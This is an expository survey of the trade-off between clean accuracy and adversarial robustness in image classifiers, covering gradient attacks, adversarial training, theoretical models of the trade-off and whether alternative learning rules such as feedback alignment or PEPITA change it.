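# The trade-off between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness, and how it varies with the learning rule

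## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and learning rules

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases come from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the neural network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. They shifted the photograph's pixel values by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, which is too small for a person to see.

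Networks become more resistant when researchers train them on such altered inputs, which is called adversarial training. This usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues report that a network with 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached only 87.3% after adversarial training. Most measurements of this loss come from networks trained with backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. Some researchers have reported that networks trained with other procedures lose less. Those reports are hard to judge because researchers use "trade-off" for several different quantities and nobody can measure the robustness of a large network exactly.

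### Perturbations and budgets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, formally define an adversarial example. They consider a classifier that picks the class with the highest score, and an input x that it correctly assigns to class c. An input z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier does not assign z to c, the distance between x and z is at most ε (the perturbation budget), and z is a valid input (for an image, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1).

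The budget's meaning depends on how one measures distance. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range. The attacker may change every value in the image at once, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Some papers, including that of Mądry and colleagues, write the same budget as ε = 8.

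The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change across all values. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could change one colour value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by the full 8 levels would give an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times that budget.

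The usual budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the much larger ImageNet dataset. Work on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, often allows an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, which is tolerable because those images are nearly black and white. Each budget is meant to be small enough that no change within it alters the true label. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but they consider testing with them useful because a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

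Changes this small can matter because a network adds up thousands of them. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a single weighted sum, wᵀx. The attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 9.6. Random noise of the same size per input mostly cancels out and would typically move the sum by less than 0.2.

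Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It falls quickly as the budget grows. For one CIFAR-10 model, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports an accuracy of 92.08% on unmodified images, 80.44% at a budget of 2/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. Two robust accuracies are comparable only if the norm and the budget match.

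### How attacks work, and why they give only an upper bound

Evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's weights. Such an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

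x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every value moves by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear two-class model this is the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ budget. A deep network's loss curves, so one large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

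The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker may restart it several times.

Measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255 and found 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. An adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable at that input, but if an attack finds none, a better one might still succeed, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

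Croce and colleagues note that computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard, even for very small networks. Certification methods prove that no adversarial example exists around particular inputs, but the lower bounds they give are often far too pessimistic. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal", meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts how "robust accuracy" became a popular name for accuracy under one fixed PGD attack, which depends on both the model and the attack's settings.

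AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to reduce this dependence, runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss. The other raises a loss based on the ratio of differences between class scores, because the cross-entropy gradient can shrink to zero when a network is extremely confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

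Testing with several attacks matters because a single attack can overstate robustness. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under the full set. This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail to find adversarial examples that exist. They re-tested 49 deterministic models from published papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a smaller gap for one network, with 55.77% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 50.72% under AutoAttack.

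AutoAttack's figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and is less reliable for unusual models. RobustBench excludes networks that have zero input gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop to produce each answer, because no standard attack handles these well. For such cases, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself. The evaluator modifies the defended model so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

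### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimize an equally weighted mix of the losses on clean inputs and FGSM examples, regenerating the examples as the weights changed. On MNIST, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error on clean digits also fell slightly, so adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues put the method in its now standard form, a minimisation over weights of a maximisation over perturbations:

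minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + η, y) ]

Here η is the perturbation and E is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD with the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With 7 PGD steps, each update needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network.

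Training with a weaker inner attack takes less compute but can fail badly. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe "catastrophic overfitting" in networks trained with one-step attacks, where accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Such a network would appear highly robust if tested only with FGSM.

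Training against stronger attacks can lower clean accuracy while adding little robustness. In one comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, raising the perturbation budget to 10/255 partway through training lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.19 points. Network size also matters, since Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every input the same label, although the same networks learned the task well under ordinary training.

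### Three quantities called "the trade-off"

The drop in clean accuracy from robust training is the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained model minus that of a robustly trained one. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses "trade-off" in this sense. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, points out that papers on robust models rarely report this drop, because they give the robust model's clean and robust accuracy but leave out the ordinary model's clean accuracy. The size of the drop depends on which ordinary model is used. Comparing against a network of the same architecture isolates the effect of the training method, while comparing against the best available classifier shows how much clean accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust model.

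The clean-robust gap is a single model's clean accuracy minus its measured robust accuracy. *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Robustness* (Tristany Farinha, Ortner and colleagues, 2023) uses this gap to compare backpropagation with PEPITA, a learning rule that feeds the output error back into the input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's robust error into its natural error (its error on clean inputs) and its "boundary error", the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The boundary error equals the true clean-robust gap. The measured gap can be smaller than this but not larger, because an attack may miss some of those inputs.

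The frontier is the curve showing the best robust accuracy available at each level of clean accuracy. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate such a curve exactly for a simple model, using prediction errors instead of accuracies. They minimise λ times the standard error plus the adversarial error, and trace the curve by varying λ. At every point on it, lowering one error raises the other. They distinguish this curve from the one that a particular training algorithm reaches with limited data, which is worse but approaches the first as the number of training examples per parameter grows. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) refers to this second kind of curve when it says that extra data pushes the "trade-off frontier" outward. A new learning rule could also push that curve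 outward without contradicting any mathematical limit, if backpropagation had not already reached the limit.

Invented numbers show how far these measures can diverge. All figures are percentages, or differences in percentage points.

| Method | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, robust training | Robust accuracy, robust training | Clean-accuracy cost | Clean-robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
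| A | 95 | 88 | 52 | 7 | 36 |
| B | 95 | 70 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 45 | 2 | 13 |

Method B loses 25 points of clean accuracy, compared with 7 for method A, and is also slightly less accurate under attack. But its gap is much smaller, so B would look better in a paper that reported only the gap. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case, a classifier that labels every input positive. On their two-class example, it has a gap of zero but is wrong half the time.

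Method C is the more awkward case for comparisons between learning rules. It loses the least accuracy and has the smallest gap, but only because it never learned the task well and had little accuracy to lose. A user would choose A, which is more accurate on both clean and attacked inputs, so neither B nor C is on the frontier if A is available.

### Backpropagation and the attacker's gradient

A learning rule is the procedure that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Adversarial training changes the inputs the network learns from, so in principle it works with any learning rule.

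Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. Consider a network with one hidden layer and, for simplicity, no bias terms. The input x passes through the weights W₁ and a nonlinear function σ, then through the weights W₂:

z₁ = W₁x,  h₁ = σ(z₁),  z₂ = W₂h₁

Let the loss be half the squared distance between the output and the target, L = ½‖z₂ − y‖². The error signal at the output is the derivative of the loss with respect to z₂, and it gives the gradient for the second layer's weights:

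δ₂ = z₂ − y,  ∂L/∂W₂ = δ₂h₁ᵀ

To reach the hidden layer, the error travels back through the transpose of W₂. The rule then multiplies it, unit by unit (the symbol ⊙), by the slope of σ:

δ₁ = (W₂ᵀδ₂) ⊙ σ′(z₁),  ∂L/∂W₁ = δ₁xᵀ

Learning subtracts a small multiple of each gradient from the corresponding weights. The attacker wants the derivative of the same loss with respect to x. Since z₁ = W₁x, one more application of the chain rule gives

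∇ₓL = W₁ᵀδ₁

and the FGSM example is x + ε · sign(W₁ᵀδ₁). The signal δ₁ that trains the first layer is therefore also the signal that guides the attack. Teymourian and colleagues make practical use of this: the backward pass that updates the weights yields the input gradient if one extends it by a single layer.

In a network with one hidden unit that passes positive values unchanged, let x = (0.6, 0.4), W₁ = (2, −1) and W₂ = 1.5. Then z₁ = 0.8 and the output is 1.2. If the target is 1, the output error is 0.2 and δ₁ = 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The learner multiplies δ₁ by the inputs to get a gradient of (0.18, 0.12) for W₁, while the attacker multiplies it by W₁ to get an input gradient of (0.6, −0.3). With a budget of 0.03 per input, the attacker raises the first input and lowers the second by that amount. This raises the output to 1.335 and nearly triples the loss, from 0.020 to 0.056.

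Tristany Farinha and colleagues postulate, based on this shared signal, that attacks harm backpropagation-trained networks more than others. The algebra alone does not establish this, because the formula for ∇ₓL holds for any network of this form, however its weights were set, so the attacker can always compute it. A different learning rule could make the network safer only by producing different weights.

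### The weight transport problem

Computing δ₁ requires W₂ᵀ, the same weights that carried activity forward, used in reverse. Neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, an objection known as the weight transport problem. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so forward and feedback connections must be physically separate. To keep the two sets of weights equal, neurons would have to send each other large numbers of synaptic weights, as Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021) explain in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*.

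Researchers who want a more plausible account of learning in the brain have therefore designed rules with other feedback pathways. Feedback alignment replaces W₂ᵀ with a fixed random matrix, and PEPITA uses no backward pass. Such rules also interest engineers, because chips can save time and energy when forward and feedback weights each stay where they are used.

People do not seem to fall for the perturbations that fool networks, and Tristany Farinha and colleagues take this as a reason to test whether brain-like learning rules make networks more robust. This reason is weak by itself, because brains differ from these networks in many other ways, and Carlini and colleagues note that people under time pressure do appear vulnerable to some adversarial images. Changing the learning rule also does not restrict the attacker, because a network trained through random feedback still computes its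 answers with its forward weights. An attacker who knows those weights can use their true transposes, even though training never used them.

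## Mathematical models in which robustness costs clean accuracy

A robustly trained network may be less accurate on clean inputs because its training was imperfect, or because the task itself involves a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Mathematical models help distinguish these explanations. They specify exactly how inputs and labels arise, so researchers can calculate the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy that any classifier could achieve. If no single classifier achieves both, no amount of data and no learning rule can remove the trade-off. These results depend on assumptions about the data that real images may not satisfy.

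### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple model with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak: each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. (Here η is the size of that mean, not a perturbation.)

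Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average has about 99.9% clean accuracy, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁.

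An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy, because x₁ is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

A classifier could also combine the two kinds of feature, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that this does not avoid the conflict. If a classifier's clean error is at most e, then against any ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more

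robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · e

The proof uses only the attack above, which gives the weak features of +1 inputs the same distribution as those of clean −1 inputs, and vice versa. An attacked +1 input whose first feature is correct has x₁ = +1 and weak features centred on −η, as does a clean −1 input whose first feature is wrong. These two kinds of input have the same distribution, so the classifier outputs +1 equally often on both. Its accuracy on the attacked inputs therefore equals its error rate on the clean ones.

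Let u be the clean error rate on inputs whose first feature is correct, and v the clean error rate on inputs whose first feature is wrong, each averaged over the two classes. Then

clean error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)·u + p·v

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p²u/(1 − p) + p·v. Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this quantity is at least the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound. A better attack could only reduce robust accuracy further.

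With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 1% clean error has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% clean error has at most 76%. At 5% clean error the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. The classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy, about 99.95%, weighs all the features by Bayes' rule, and its robust accuracy is at most about 1%.

The result depends on the reliable feature being imperfect. If p were 1, x₁ alone would give perfect accuracy on clean and attacked inputs, so the conflict would disappear. The attacker's budget must also be large enough to make the weak features look as though they came from the other class. This budget is small in high dimensions. Keeping the averaging classifier at 99.9% accuracy requires η = 3/√d, so the attacker needs a budget of 6/√d, which is 0.6 for a hundred weak features and 0.006 for a million.

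The proof does not depend on how the classifier is trained, so within this model the bound holds for backpropagation, PEPITA and any other learning rule. Training does determine which kind of classifier results. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a standard margin-based loss, for p at most 0.975 and η at least 4/√d. Minimising the clean loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss makes the classifier ignore the weak features, and its clean and robust accuracies both equal p.

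They also checked this on real data, with linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens. An ℓ∞ attack exploits every weight, so a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label exceeds roughly ε. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels below such a threshold, while the ordinary one used even very weakly correlated pixels. The researchers then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most correlated pixels. Classifiers that used just a few of these pixels were more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

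### Errors near the decision boundary

The same conflict appears when Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error and boundary error. An attacker may also leave an input unchanged, so every input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a robust error, and the rest are correctly classified inputs near the boundary. If the sign of a score f(X) gives the prediction, then

robust error = P(f(X)Y ≤ 0) + P(f(X)Y > 0 and X is within ε of the decision boundary)

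The first term is the natural error and the second is the boundary error. In the worked example above, the averaging classifier has a natural error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%. The classifier that uses only x₁ has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

This equation holds for every classifier and every dataset, so it does not by itself show that robustness reduces clean accuracy. A classifier might reduce both terms at once. Zhang and colleagues add an example in which that is impossible. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε, with labels that alternate from one strip to the next. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. The always-positive classifier mentioned earlier achieves the lowest possible robust error, 50%.

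The trade-off in this example arises entirely because the strips are so narrow that a permitted perturbation can move an input into a region where a different label is correct. The usual perturbation budgets for images are meant to prevent this. A rival account of the trade-off starts from the distance between real classes.

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on robust error that a training algorithm can minimise. The number of errors changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The bound replaces it with two smooth quantities: the loss on clean inputs, and a penalty for producing different outputs on an input and its perturbed version. The training method TRADES minimises a weighted sum of the two. Zhang and colleagues prove that no bound of this form could be tighter for all data distributions. They do this by constructing distributions on which the bound is nearly exact,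 so the proof does not estimate how much clean accuracy is lost on any particular dataset.

### Gaussian classes, balance and the choice of norm

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, calculated the best robust classifier exactly for two Gaussian classes. Inputs with label +1 are centred on a vector μ and inputs with label −1 on −μ, with variance 1 in every direction. A share π of the inputs has label +1. The classifier with the highest clean accuracy predicts the sign of

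xᵀμ − q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π)

The number q is zero when the classes are equally common. Against an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖, the length of μ, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy predicts the sign of

(1 − ε/‖μ‖) · xᵀμ − q/2

The attacker's best move is to push every input by ε towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving each class centre inwards by ε.

If the classes are balanced, the factor in front of xᵀμ cannot change the sign, so the two classifiers are identical and robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this classifier still has a gap between its clean accuracy (84.1%) and its robust accuracy (69.1%), so a large gap is not evidence that robustness lowers clean accuracy.

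Imbalance creates a cost. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with the same ‖μ‖ and ε but with only 20% of inputs in the +1 class. The threshold that xᵀμ must exceed for a prediction of +1 is 0.69 for the best clean classifier and 1.39 for the best robust one. Their formulas give these accuracies:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
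| 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62.1% |
| 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35.0% |

Overall clean accuracy drops by 2.5 points. Only the rarer class loses accuracy, while the common class gains because the boundary moves away from it.

Dobriban and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian distributions to show that for any classifier, however complex, some linear classifier does at least as well on both clean and attacked inputs. According to the theorem, among all regions with a given probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it is extended by ε on every side.

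Dobriban and colleagues study three classes arranged along a line, where minimizing robust error can require never predicting one of them. In one example, the middle class makes up 30% of inputs, and a classifier that never predicts it has a lower robust error than the classifier with the best clean accuracy. If the middle region is narrower than 2ε, the attacker can push every input out of it, so the region doesn't reduce robust error on the middle class and leaves less space for the other two. A slight change in the class proportions can abruptly switch the best choice between ignoring the middle class and including it. They prove this for classifiers that divide the line into three intervals, and conjecture that no other classifier has a lower robust error.

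CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so imbalance cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy there, but the choice of norm might. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best robust linear classifier moves every coordinate of μ towards zero by ε and removes those of size ε or less. Suppose the classes are balanced, one feature has mean 1 and a hundred others have mean 0.1. The best clean classifier uses all 101 features and has 92.1% clean accuracy, but only 73.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. The best robust linear classifier at that budget uses only the first feature and has 84.1% clean accuracy and 81.6% robust accuracy.

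This is the same conflict as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, and it arises because the features differ in strength. If all the informative features had equally large means, moving those means towards zero together would leave the classifier unchanged, and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

### Linear regression, noise and sample size

To calculate their frontier for linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues assume that the true output is xᵀθ₀ plus random noise with variance σ², where the features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. A model that predicts xᵀθ has an average squared error on clean inputs of

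S = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget moves x along the direction of θ. This changes the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖, and the attacker chooses whichever direction makes the existing error larger. An error of size |r| becomes |r| + ε‖θ‖. Squaring this and averaging over r gives the adversarial error:

A = S + 2ε‖θ‖ · √(2S/π) + ε²‖θ‖²

The clean error is lowest when θ equals the true coefficients θ₀. The adversarial error also grows with the size of the coefficients, so reducing it means shrinking them below their true values. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every point on the frontier is θ₀ multiplied by some factor. With ‖θ₀‖ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true coefficients give a clean error of 1 and an adversarial error of 2.05. Multiplying them by about 0.52 lowers the adversarial error to its minimum of 1.76 and raises the clean error to 1.23.

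At small budgets, this result requires label noise. If σ is zero, the true coefficients minimise both the clean and adversarial errors for every budget below √(2/π), about 0.8. With any noise, some shrinking of the coefficients reduces the adversarial error at every budget.

These calculations describe the best possible model, but when examples are limited, adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues find that when a model has more parameters than training examples, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowers the clean error, probably because penalising large coefficients keeps the model from fitting noise. With ten examples per parameter, the benefit almost disappears, and the clean error soon rises as the budget grows. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in neural networks, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training raised clean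 accuracy with few training images and lowered it with the whole set. An experiment on a small dataset could therefore fail to show a trade-off even if the task has one.

The training loss can also matter. Dobriban and colleagues trained robust linear classifiers on increasingly large samples from two balanced Gaussian classes with five features. As the sample grew, the difference between robust and clean error remained large with a linear loss but shrank with the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is classified correctly by a sufficient margin.

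### A condition that does not depend on one distribution

Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, looks for the feature that such examples share. Bahmani revised the paper in September 2025, which makes it one of the more recent additions to the theory. The argument starts from a simple observation: if a prediction changes sharply between an input and a nearby point, it cannot be close to the correct answer at both. For regression with half the squared error as the loss, this leads to

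clean loss + adversarial loss ≥ L / 6

where L is the largest squared change in the prediction within the budget, averaged over inputs. In classification, the sum of clean and robust error is at least the share of inputs that lie within ε of a decision boundary.

Robustness therefore requires giving up accuracy whenever every predictor with nearly the best clean performance changes sharply around typical inputs. The inequality does not assume Gaussian data or a linear model, but applying it requires knowing what the nearly optimal predictors look like, and nobody knows this for photographs. Bahmani analyzes one family in detail, in which the output is a power of a weighted sum of the inputs. For this family, robustness above a certain perturbation budget is impossible without a substantial loss of accuracy, and the analysis suggests that higher powers worsen the trade-off.

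Bahmani also warns against generalising from the earlier models, most of which have a linear or similarly simple predictor that is nearly optimal. One reason for caution comes from work, summarised by Bahmani, on data with hidden low-dimensional structure, where a few hidden variables generate all the features of an input. If each hidden variable affects the features strongly enough relative to the budget, the boundary error of the most accurate classifier shrinks to zero as the number of features grows. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε and d features, the weakest effect must be much larger than ε√d. A large number of features therefore does not make a trade-off inevitable. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the trade-off comes from thousands of features that are each only faintly informative and have independent noise.

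### Predictive but fragile features in images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images do contain features of this kind. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the worked example at the start of this section, the average for x₁ falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack, while the average for each weak feature falls from 0.03 to −0.03.

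In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training image, they recorded the activity of the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then took another image, chosen without regard to the label, and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity. They gave the new image the label of the training image whose activity it matched. Since the adversarially trained network presumably doesn't use non-robust features, matching its activity should carry over only the robust ones.

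They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and it was accurate on the original test set and resisted attacks. As a control, they built a second set with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one. Training on that set gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. The results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that produced the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) quotes usefulness scores from these experiments that correspond to a clean accuracy of 85.4% for the first set and 82.3% for the control.

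The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged to a person but carry the label "cat". In one version they chose the target at random, so the visible content gave almost no help in predicting the new label. In another they used a fixed rule to choose the target from the original class. Networks trained on these apparently mislabelled images still classified ordinary test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of unmodified images.

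If robust training removes such patterns, clean accuracy would fall. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these experiments, reports that without non-robust features, networks were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images. The explanation also assumes that fragile features carry information about the label that robust features lack. The second experiment shows that fragile features can be sufficient for good accuracy, but not that they are necessary. The first is more direct evidence, but the network trained on the new images was also less accurate than the robust network used to make them, so some of the loss may come from how the researchers built the images.

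Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to supervised classification. They built robust and non-robust training sets by a similar procedure, trained networks on them without labels, and then trained a simple classifier on the resulting representations. With contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, the robust CIFAR-10 set gave 79% of the accuracy obtained with the original images. The non-robust set gave 43%, and 31% with the least successful of the four methods tested. They also found that networks trained on the robust set had limited robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget, so the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues probably overstated how much robustness the data alone can provide.

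These findings narrow the account but do not refute it, because adversarial training lowers supervised accuracy, and a shortcut that works only for supervised classification can still raise that accuracy. On this account, a learning rule that led networks to ignore fragile features would make them more robust, but they would lose whatever clean accuracy those features supply. To make networks robust without that loss, a rule would need to find robust features that backpropagation misses.

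*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still cites Tsipras and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues to explain the trade-off, but other work from 2026 attributes part of the loss of clean accuracy to adversarial training itself. *Robust Alignment* identified the CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with a tenth of the usual 8/255 budget. Reducing the perturbations on those images during training had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction raised its clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly weakened robustness. The paper also proves, for a Gaussian model, that extra unlabelled data can close a gap between the lower bounds on clean and robust error, which fits the rival view that the trade-off comes from having too few examples. The experiment is more telling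 than the proof, because a loss of clean accuracy that brings no robustness cannot be the unavoidable loss that the mathematical models describe.

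## Evidence that accuracy and robustness can coexist

If training causes part of the accuracy loss, a better training method could recover it. Some researchers argue that all of the loss is avoidable on standard image datasets. They point out that an accurate and robust classifier must exist if permitted perturbations cannot make images from different classes identical. This does not establish that such a classifier can be trained on the available data.

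### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. An attacker who can move each image by at most ε cannot make two images coincide if they are more than 2ε apart. The table gives the smallest distances in the ℓ∞ norm.

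| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Training image to training image | Test image to training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy training images, such as an SVHN digit that appears twice, once labelled one and once labelled five. All the distances exceed 2ε, and the MNIST distance would do so even at the larger budget of ε = 0.3.

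Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes permit a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For an input x, give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r

and predict the class with the lowest score. An unmodified input scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input changes its distance to each class by no more than the distance moved, so a perturbation smaller than r changes each score by less than 1. The correct class still scores below 1 and the others above 1, so the prediction stays the same.

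This classifier works because its scores change slowly around the data, a property called local Lipschitzness that ordinary networks lack. Yang and colleagues searched for the steepest change in the scores near each CIFAR-10 test image. This maximum averaged 426 per unit of ℓ∞ distance for an ordinary network and 13 for one trained with TRADES.

### From separated images to separated classes

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof concerns all possible inputs, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. They argue that near-identical images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

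Distances between samples are weak evidence that classes are separated, however, because points in a high-dimensional space are usually far apart even when their distributions overlap. For example, in the model of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair from opposite classes in a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞. That is over thirty times the required 2ε of 0.12, yet no classifier for that model is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues note that the model's Gaussian classes extend without limit and so are not separated, which distances between samples would not have revealed.

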